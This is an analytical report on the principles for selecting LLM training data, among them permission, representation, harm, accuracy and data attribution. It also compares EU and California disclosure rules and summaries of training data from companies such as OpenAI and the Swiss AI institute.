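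About 52% of the authors were American and 20% British. Asking for the "global literary canon" instead of the "literary canon" only raised the share of authors with a nationality from outside Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia from 14% to 20%. The global top ten included only two works from outside Europe and the United States, *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

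Whether the lists are biased depends on the comparison. White writers made up 77% of the American authors, more than their 58% share of the US population but less than their 89% share of American authors published in 2018. Women made up 41% of all the authors, a much larger share than in traditional canons. Toro Isaza and Kopp put women at 5% of Bloom's canon, but that can't be right for the 26 writers he discusses at length, since they include Jane Austen, Emily Dickinson, George Eliot and Virginia Woolf. British authors were greatly overrepresented compared with Britain's 3% share of world publishing, but the researchers wrote every prompt in English and tested only American companies' models.

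The researchers suspect that the cause is pretraining text that discusses a small range of authors, though they can't rule out fine-tuning. A model can recommend a novel that isn't in its training data if the data includes reviews and forum posts about it. The overall top ten includes *The Great Gatsby*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *1984* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, all staples of American high schools, but only two of Bloom's 26 writers, Austen and Cervantes. That looks more like a school syllabus than a critic's canon, which is roughly what one would expect from Guillory's argument. Classes that study *The Great Gatsby* generate essays, study guides and requests for homework help that a crawler can collect.

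## Which inclusion principles can be stated and defended?

Bishops, hadith scholars, professors and librarians gave a fairly small number of reasons for admitting a text, and developers now apply most of them through filters. The table lists eight principles, each with an older use and the nearest equivalent in a training pipeline.

| Principle | Older use | Equivalent in a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
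| Permission of the author | No close match, though the Qianlong Emperor promised to return owners' books | Obeying robots.txt; accepting only certain licences |
| Known origin | Apostolic authorship; a hadith's chain of transmitters | Source records; lists of blocked sites |
| Representation | Stanford's compulsory works by women and minorities | Targets for languages and topics |
| Avoidance of harm | The Qianlong Emperor's bans | Banned words; toxicity classifiers |
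| Accuracy | Checking Chinese local histories against government records | Deleting medical claims that lack a reference |
| Merit | Bloom's test of whether a work demands rereading | Likeness to a reference set |
| Wide use | Eusebius's survey of what churches accepted | Links and upvotes |
| Measured usefulness | Athanasius's list of books for teaching newcomers | Benchmark scores of models trained on the text |

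A principle makes a good public rule if outsiders can check whether a developer followed it, and if the reason behind it justifies leaving texts out. Few of the eight principles do well on both tests.

### Permission and known origin

Permission is the easiest principle to state, and three teams have built large corpora on it. The moral argument is that writers should have a say in what companies make from their work. The practical one is that a team can publish text it has the right to share, so outsiders can inspect it. Courts are still deciding whether the law requires permission, and these teams are stricter than most developers.

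*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, such as old books and newspapers, government papers, scientific articles and code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) follows the Open Definition, a published standard under which anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of the training data for a Dutch government-funded model. Each text collection had to be useful, free for commercial use and low in harmful or biased content.

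| | Common Corpus | Common Pile | GPT-NL Public Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes, about the same amount of text | 523 billion tokens, 36 billion of them Dutch |
| Languages | Many, nine of them with at least 10 billion tokens | Mainly English | Mainly Dutch, English and German |
| Wikipedia | Included | Included | Excluded |
| OpenAlex papers | Included | Excluded | Included |
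| YouTube Commons transcripts | Included | Excluded | Included in Dutch translation |

The teams disagree about Wikipedia because of a guess about its share-alike licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues assume that a trained model could count as an adaptation, in which case a company couldn't keep a model trained on Wikipedia to itself. They instead used facts from Wikidata, a related database without that condition, and had a program turn them into Dutch sentences.

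The disagreement about OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers, and YouTube Commons is about where their licence information came from. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, rejected both because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holders had supplied it. People sometimes repost someone else's work under an open licence, which is known as licence laundering. Hadith critics faced a similar problem with forged chains of transmitters. Instead of using YouTube Commons, the Common Pile team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.

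The best argument for known origin is that without it nobody can check permission, or much else about a text. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) observe in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that archives document where their holdings came from, while most pretraining corpora have few or no such records. But requiring known origin for inclusion would keep out good anonymous writing. The churches accepted Hebrews without knowing who wrote it, and a patient who describes a drug's side effects online may have good reason to hide her name. A duty to keep records, including a record that the author is unknown, avoids this problem.

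Checking where text comes from takes time, which favours large websites. Van Oort and colleagues started from pages in seven Common Crawl releases that appeared to carry a Creative Commons licence, including 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch. They dropped sites with unsuitable licences and, of the rest, checked by hand only those with more than 250,000 words. This left 37 million words. A small website could be excluded even if its owner had given permission in the right form.

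Most people who write web pages never choose a licence, and these rules count that as a refusal. Those who did choose one may not have had AI in mind, but Kandpal and colleagues note that most open licences cover "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", which includes AI training.

### What permission costs and what it leaves open

Training only on permitted text reduces performance less than one might expect. Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile. Comma beat models of the same size and training length on more than half the benchmarks, and did especially well on programming and academic knowledge. It did worse on physical common sense and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how everyday situations continue. When the team compared corpora using smaller models, those trained on FineWeb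 did best on most tests.

EleutherAI, which helped create the corpus, attributes the gap in its announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, to FineWeb's larger pool of text, which allowed stricter filtering. Kandpal and colleagues also point to subject matter, because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport. Their explanation fits the results better, since the Common Pile model was ahead on academic questions and behind on everyday ones.

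Comma's rivals in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a version of Comma on two trillion tokens, but had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Training only on text used with permission therefore looks feasible for a small model, but these experiments don't show that it is for a large one.

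The results for Common Corpus are harder to interpret. Langlais and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, nearly matching the 79.9% scored by Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Van Oort and colleagues report no model results.

A licence also doesn't show whether a text is worth including. Municipal council papers make up 39% of GPT-NL's Dutch text, and patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, because governments publish such documents freely, while most living novelists don't release their work that way. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well, which leaves the judgement of value to whoever picked the tests.

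### Representation and harm

Common Corpus contains about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, according to van Oort and colleagues. This is 0.4% of the total, slightly more than Dutch speakers' share of the world's population. Van Oort and colleagues still consider Dutch under-represented there, and most of the Dutch text is about 140 years old. A corpus can therefore give a language its proportional share and still serve its speakers badly, which is a reason to require a minimum amount of recent text rather than a proportional share.

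Developers can also meet a minimum without achieving much. About 17% of GPT-NL's Dutch text is machine-translated from English and Spanish YouTube transcripts. Van Oort and colleagues value the transcripts for the variety of their authors, but presumably few of those authors are Dutch. The transcripts may teach a model Dutch vocabulary but little about the Netherlands. A better rule would count only text that speakers of the language produced.

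Somebody still has to decide which languages and communities get a minimum. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model always has a position, partly set by its corpus, and that people should be able to locate, own and contest it. A developer could apply this to a corpus by publishing a list of the communities it set out to serve, which would be easier to dispute than a claim to represent everyone.

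The case for avoiding harm is strongest for narrow, dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filters can largely keep such knowledge out of a model. The principle gives much less guidance when a text is both offensive and historically valuable, because filtering it and keeping it can both be reasonable. Langlais and colleagues expected old books and newspapers to pass on the prejudices of their time, so they built a toxicity classifier to filter them. Van Oort and colleagues found a lot of harmful content in Dutch archives but kept these collections for what they record about Dutch culture.

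As a compromise, the GPT-NL team generally repeats a collection less often in training if it considers it risky, and it publishes the risk ratings. But TNO, the Dutch research organisation that runs the project, lists "excluding harmful content" among the strict criteria on its web page *GPT‑NL*, without saying that the team knowingly kept some.

### Accuracy, merit and wide use

Accuracy has an advantage over merit as an inclusion principle because evidence can settle many factual disputes. Yet filters hardly test for it. GPT-3's classifier gave reliable and unreliable news similar scores, and Darwin-CC's medical rule would keep a false claim if it came with a reference. Accuracy is also the wrong standard for novels and prayers, and applying it to old medical books would remove what doctors used to believe from the training data. An accuracy rule limited to current reference works and health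 advice is easier to defend if it names the authority that settles disputes. The choice of authority can favour one side, as it did in the *Siku Quanshu*.

The argument for selecting texts by merit is that a corpus has limited room and a good writer offers more per page. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, report that engineers commonly believe fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations, but that hardly anyone has examined this belief. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) argues that the value of literary training text depends on which abilities researchers test. It suggests comparing old fiction, recent fiction, ordinary prose and literary scholarship while holding the amount of training constant.

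That experiment would be worth running, but it would measure only usefulness. Anyone who thinks *Middlemarch* belongs in a corpus even if it doesn't raise any score is relying on somebody's judgement of the book. A public rule can specify whose judgement to use, for example by admitting every winner of certain prizes, but it still depends on that judgement. Quality classifiers are a poor substitute, since the rebuilt GPT-3 filter ranked prize-winning poetry and plays below self-published novels.

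Wide use, by contrast, is easy to count but hard to defend. It pools many people's judgements and needs no official to approve each text, but people can manufacture popularity. The Chinese state-scripted articles that Waight and colleagues traced are common online largely because other sites copy them. Giving extra weight to the most common texts would reward the censors. Even genuine popularity favours writers whom other people already link to.

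### Usefulness and data attribution

Measured usefulness is the most directly testable of the eight principles, because one can train a model on the text and see what improves. The principle fails when the tests leave something out, such as a dialect.

Testing whole collections in this way also doesn't explain which texts helped or why. Data attribution tries to find out by estimating how much particular training texts contributed to a model's behaviour. In the simplest case, the effect of removing a document is

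f(θ′) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, θ′ for the parameters it would have had without the document, and f for some measure of behaviour, such as how often the model writes something toxic. Retraining a model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers use approximations.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these estimates to find new inclusion criteria, but warns against just adding more of whatever helped before. Once a model has learned arithmetic, the pages it learned from may no longer help, while harder pages may only then become useful. The value of a text depends on what the model has already learned, what else is in the mixture and how much training remains.

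Their plan is to look for a property that the influential texts share, turn it into a cheap selection rule and test the rule on a different corpus. A property has an advantage over a ranking of documents, which is only good for the training run that produced it. It also gives outsiders something to argue with. Matlin and colleagues separate five claims that a developer might make along the way:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves unproven |
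|---|---|---|
| These texts contributed to the behaviour | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That similar texts will help in future |
| A shared property explains why | Reading the texts and considering rival explanations | That the model really depends on that property |
| The pattern predicts new cases | Predictions checked against separate evidence | That changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
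| Changing the data helps | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the rule works elsewhere |
| The data changed how the model works inside | A separately tested account linking data, internal workings and behaviour | That this points to the best rule for future data |

They apply this scheme to a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who traced the toxic output of a small model to its training text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and odd words in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When the researchers left the documents in and penalised small clusters of toxic words during training, toxicity fell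 by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

The experiment is good evidence that the change worked on that corpus. Matlin and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the rule would work on other text, or that the rule beats a simple word classifier once the compute needed for attribution is included.

Other attribution research supports this caution. *GRASP* (2026), which presents an attribution method, warns against treating a score as proof that a single document caused a behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies documents that strongly activate the internal features behind emergent misalignment. The researchers had to search a substitute corpus because the models' training data is secret, and they couldn't afford to train models with and without the documents. Someone else would need to test their result before it could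 justify excluding anything.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their proposal fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat existing selection methods on new corpora with the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rules. They also say that a developer never gains permission to use a text because of what it contributes. A larger gap is that attribution takes f, the measure of performance, as given. It can help a developer find pages that improve exam scores, but not decide whether exam scores matter more than understanding a minority language.

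### Where the comparison with canons breaks down

The bishops and scholars who disputed the *Shepherd* could read it, but a developer can't read billions of texts and must apply a principle through a proxy. The proxy's error rate therefore matters more than any single decision. The GPT-NL team reads samples from each collection, especially texts close to a filter's cut-off, partly because a Dutch language detector can rate a dialect as "less Dutch" and remove it. Sampling finds such mistakes, but it can't show that every text was treated fairly.

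Older canons mostly sorted texts into a few classes, whereas a corpus gives each text a weight. A page that the model reads once in two trillion tokens is included but may have no noticeable effect. A rule about which texts to admit therefore needs a second rule about how often to repeat them. Otherwise, a developer could include a community's writing but give it almost no weight.

Readers of a canon also know what is in it and can often find the works it leaves out. Someone who asks a model for advice doesn't see the texts behind the answer or the ones a filter removed, so she can't make up for an omission she doesn't know about.

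Mistakes are also harder to reverse than they were for Luther, who could reprint his Bible, or than they are for a librarian, who can put a book back on the shelf. Properly removing a text from a trained model means retraining it, and Matlin and colleagues note that behaviour can return after attempts to make a model forget without fully retraining it. The corpus itself may be just as hard to recall, as Desai and colleagues show with BookCorpus, which academics built for a different purpose and Google reused to train BERT. Its creators stopped distributing it, but copies are still available. GPT-NL's developers plan to release their model under a controlled licence so that they know who has it and can tell users when, for example, an author withdraws a text. This is a sensible precaution, but users still have to act on the message.

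### One page under four principles

In this invented example, a retired pharmacist in the northern Netherlands keeps a small website in Gronings, the regional dialect. On one page, she warns her neighbours not to take ibuprofen with blood thinners unless a doctor agrees. The advice is sound, but she gives no references, and the site has no licence or robots.txt file.

- **Accuracy** favours including the page, since any pharmacist would confirm the warning. A filter that looks for references would remove it.
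- **Representation** favours including it and repeating it several times, because there is so little Gronings online.
- **Permission** keeps it out of a corpus that requires an open licence. A developer who only honours robots.txt would take it.
- **Measured usefulness** gives no reason to keep it. The warning is already on thousands of Dutch and English pages, and the developer's benchmarks contain no Gronings.

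Better information would resolve some of this disagreement. The developer could write to the pharmacist and add a test of Gronings to its benchmarks. If she agrees and the test shows that pages like hers help, all four principles would support including hers.

Suppose instead that she refuses, and so do most of the other people who write in Gronings. The developer must then choose between their wishes and the interests of speakers who want a model that understands them, and more measurement won't help with that choice. Even if she agrees, repeating her page makes the model more likely to memorise it and reproduce her wording, which she may not have expected. Whoever sets the number of repetitions decides how much of that risk she bears for the sake of the dialect.

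### Which principles can become rules

A developer can already make permission and known origin public rules by listing the licences it accepts, stating what it does when an author hasn't said whether a text may be used, and recording each text's source. Avoiding harm works as a rule for named categories, such as private records or laboratory methods for weapons, if the developer also publishes the filter's error rates. Representation can be stated as a minimum amount of text by a language's own speakers. Accuracy works as a rule only for subjects with an agreed authority. Usefulness can't be a rule until the developer publishes the tests it uses, and a rule based on merit must name who judges it. Wide use is simple to state as a rule, but it is too easily manipulated to count for much by itself.

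Even good rules will conflict, and some conflicts need a person or body with the power to settle them. Someone has to decide whether to include authors who refuse when few others write in their language, whether to include archives that are both hateful and valuable, and how many benchmark points to give up for a language that few customers speak. *Lessons from Archives* (2019) describes an archival procedure that divides up such work. Committees write the mission statement and the collection policy, while professional staff appraise and process individual sources. The paper calls such layers of review and record-keeping "unheard of" in machine learning. In a training pipeline, engineers would still set the thresholds, but only after a committee had decided whether the pharmacist's refusal outweighs her neighbours' interest in the dialect and had recorded its reasons.

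## What must developers disclose, and does disclosure make them accountable?

A committee could record its reasons for leaving out a page in Gronings and never show them to anyone who speaks the dialect. Even if it published them, the speakers might have no way to question the decision or get it changed. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, separates publishing information from being accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. It has four main parts:

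1. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can ask questions.
3. The forum can pass judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity.

Accountability requires an obligation to explain, though the obligation can be informal. A company that only volunteers information can stop when the information becomes awkward. Bovens calls openness an important prerequisite for accountability because a forum needs something to examine. He doesn't think openness is enough, because publishing information doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. By this test, a developer could publish its whole corpus and still not be accountable for it.

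### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Researchers devised standard forms for describing datasets years before these laws. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018. In it, a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Bender and Friedman's data statement, from the same year, is for language datasets and describes which texts the creators chose and why, which variety of a language the texts represent, and who wrote or labelled them. Google researchers introduced data cards in 2022, which contain much of the same information in a layout also meant for non-specialists.

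Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for 2,000 film reviews that earlier researchers had taken from an internet newsgroup to test whether a program could tell praise from criticism. The datasheet includes a question about whether the people concerned knew about the collection. Gebru and colleagues answered that the reviewers presumably knew their posts were public, but nobody had told them about this use.

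Such forms suit a small collection made for one purpose. Nobody could describe the writers of billions of web pages, because researchers can't tell which country most of the pages come from. Bender and Friedman's question about why the creators chose the texts is easier to answer at that scale, because the creators chose most of them by applying a fairly small set of rules.

Open projects such as the Pile have published datasheets, but voluntary documentation is patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face's model-sharing site in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, which is like a datasheet but describes a model. Anyone can upload a model there, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest companies.

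### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence on what large companies disclose comes from an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, including whether a company discloses the five main sources of each kind of data and the purpose of any processing.

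The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, including how they acquired it and what it contained. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results.

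The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the team made several of them harder to meet. Four companies were also scored for the first time. They got 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs had published its models' energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but didn't in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

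The index team acts as a forum in Bovens's sense, since it asks questions and passes judgement. A low score is mildly embarrassing, but no company has to answer. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which can presumably insist on answers in a way that individual users can't.

### What the European Union's form asks

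The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-weight ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for this summary, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

| Field | What the developer must give | What it can leave out |
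|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contacts, date of release in the EU, any earlier model it modified | Nothing important |
| Amount and type of data | For text, one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion; also languages, types of content and latest collection date | The exact size and the proportions of the mixture |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
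| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video | The names of publishers |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Crawled pages | The crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domains and all individual pages |
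| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much |
| Synthetic data | The names of models on the market that wrote it, and information about any others | How much |
| Other data | A description, for example of text that people wrote for the company | Details of the instructions they followed |
| Copyright | How it respects owners who opt out of data mining | Which works it used |
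| Illegal content | A general description of how it removes such content | How it selects data for other reasons |

The last row leaves out most of the filtering this report covers. Under the Commission's instructions, measures against illegal content don't include "data selection practices", such as those that make a model more capable. The Commission explains in its notice that it wanted to protect companies' secrets about exactly how they curate data. A developer can therefore comply without mentioning a quality classifier that removed most of the available pages. If it used only part of a large public dataset, it must indicate its general approach, but "quality filtering" might well be enough.

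The rule on domain names is more demanding. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, so a developer that gathered text from 40 million domains would have to name 4 million. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. Because of the ranking, a small personal website would probably not be listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell owners of unlisted sites on request whether their content was used.

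The rule also doesn't apply to Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, so a company could get all its web text from Common Crawl without naming a single website. For companies with their own crawlers, the wording is ambiguous. Bertuzzi's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether to rank domains separately for text, images and other types of data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that "size" could mean file size or number of tokens.

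### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish summaries began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began, and must explain any gaps they can't fill. The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

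The prospect of enforcement seems to have at least gotten companies to publish something. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and a fifth document that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By August 7, their research group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but didn't have one.

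The August review found that no company had named the websites it crawls in its summary, although the form asks for them. Most companies that used Common Crawl didn't say which release they used, and some summaries were hard to find.

The lab's grades measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the January assessment, although the form requires it to disclose very little about licensed data. The lab also counts optional fields, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean a company broke the law.

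Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for the public and another for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

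### Two summaries compared

Two summaries from summer 2026 show how much discretion the form leaves: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
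| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no release named | 18 named, nearly all with their licences |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", a box that isn't on the official form | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | Yes, with no details |
| Domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | Missing |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | None |
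| Synthetic data | By GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models | Yes, with no details |
| Illegal content | Steps that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | A toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data |

The nurse would learn from OpenAI's summary that she can block GPTBot in her robots.txt file, but not whether OpenAI had already used her account of the ward or filtered it out. The Apertus team names its English web datasets, so she could download them and search for her page. If it wasn't there, she could score it with the quality classifiers, which the team says it makes available.

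Detail also lets readers catch possible mistakes. The Apertus team says it excluded data with share-alike licences, yet it lists the licence of one speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence. The team may have used only the part that isn't share-alike, as it says it did for two other datasets. Readers can ask the team whether it did, but OpenAI's summary rarely gives enough detail for such a precise question.

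Apertus doesn't meet every requirement either. In its summary, the team confirms that it used crawlers and synthetic data but leaves out the crawler's name, the domain names and the models that wrote the synthetic text. OpenAI's summary is more informative on the last point. The lab gave Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, compared with C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra. Those grades seem fair overall, although the Apertus summary is useful largely because it links to public data and code.

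### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022, and companies had to start publishing summaries on January 1, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics that each "high-level summary" must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. what the data does for the system
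3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the kinds of data
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when it collected the data, and whether it still does
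11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

The ninth topic goes further than the EU's form because developers must state a purpose. A developer could, for example, explain why it prefers pages that resemble forum answers. So far companies have chosen to answer in general terms. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's "high-level" wording.

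The law has no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has asked for money to do so.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, which would breach the First Amendment. It also calls the law too vague, and argues that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". In a later brief, the company argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

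California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, like other disclosures sellers must make. It argues that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. On trade secrets, the state points out that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to publish.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than other speech. In the extract that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, he reasons that the law gives people the information they need to decide whether to use a model. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand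 such information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but legal experts worry that a broad ruling for the company would endanger other AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Lawfare notes that the outcome of such cases can depend on how strictly a court examines the law.

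California has the better argument on trade secrets while the summaries remain this vague, because a rival could probably learn little from the phrase "public internet data". But the vagueness weakens the state's other argument, that disclosure helps customers choose, since they can't compare two models if both companies list much the same broad sources. If the law required enough detail to help them choose, xAI's trade secret complaint would be more plausible.

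### Whether full lists would work

A stricter California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer copyright owners who ask whether their works were used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2025 that small developers in particular couldn't comply. Web pages often don't identify a copyright owner, and there is no complete database of owners.

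The objection is strong against a list of works and owners, but weaker against a list of web addresses. Crawlers record where each page came from, so a developer that keeps those records can search them for a domain. Apertus and Olmo 3 go further and publish most of their data. A law could require companies to say whether they used pages from a given site, and leave the site's owner to prove copyright. Text that a company bought, scanned or had a model rewrite would be harder to trace this way.

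Copyright owners can already get answers by suing. In one case, Meta identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge called the idea that there were only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. This is what Bovens means by questioning, and a published summary doesn't allow it. But a lawsuit is expensive, and it deals with whether a company was entitled to use a text, so it won't help someone whose complaint is that a filter excluded her writing.

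### What was included, and why

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even much more detailed summaries of training data would reveal little about why a company chose the data or how anyone could contest the choice. He adds that documentation usually presents a messy series of decisions as a tidy sequence, which hides the points where the developer could have decided differently. For example, he notes that companies don't reveal how their web crawlers prioritize pages.

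He is right about the EU's form, which exempts most selection from disclosure, but he slightly undervalues the disclosure of contents. Google didn't mention dialect when it gave its reason for C4's banned-word list, and researchers found the list's effect on African American English by examining the text. Stated reasons can also be unreliable, as the disputes over the *Shepherd* and 2 Peter suggest, so outsiders need data to check them against.

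The table applies Bovens's test to each arrangement.

| | Must the developer explain its choices? | Can somebody question it? | What do they judge? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and similar forms | No, though the forms ask for reasons | Readers can, but it needn't reply | Nothing formally | Reputation |
| Transparency Index | No | The index team | How much it discloses | Reputation |
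| EU summary | It must describe sources, but not most selection | The AI Office | Whether the summary is adequate | Corrections, fines |
| AB 2013 | Yes, but only in general terms | The state, if it brings a case | Whether the summary is adequate | Probably penalties under other state law |

The EU comes closest to full accountability, since its AI Office can question a company and punish it. But the office judges only the company's summary of its training data. It could fine a company for failing to name a crawler, yet a company could filter out nearly all the Gronings text on the web without having to answer for it, as long as it described its sources accurately.

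### Reasons, rejected sources, audits and challenges

Disclosure requirements would need several additions to make companies accountable for how they select data. The easiest is a written explanation of each filter, giving the criterion, the measurable proxy for it and why the developer chose it. CuraWeb's developers published their grading instructions, so readers can dispute the low marks for ghost stories. The main drawback is that spammers could write pages to suit a published rule. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the criterion and withholding the exact threshold.

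A complete list of rejected pages would be enormous and would include private and illegal material. A sample would be enough, together with removal rates for each language, subject and large website. The editors of the *Siku Quanshu* described thousands of works they had left out, and a filter's score for a rejected page is a start on a similar record. OpenAI's summary already includes one useful detail of this kind. The company uses a public US government list of websites notorious for piracy when deciding which domains to exclude.

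Outside auditors could see data that a company won't publish, which would answer much of xAI's objection about rivals. An auditor could take pages written by two groups, run them through the developer's own filter and compare how many remain. This needn't take long. If the filter keeps 10% of one group's pages and 8% of the other's, a sample of about 3,200 pages from each would reveal the difference four times out of five. Native speakers would have to check which group wrote each page, since automatic dialect labels are unreliable.

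Auditors still need a standard to judge against. The developer may reply that the pages its filter removed were worse, and somebody has to decide whether that answer is good enough. The audit reports would also have to reach people who can act on them.

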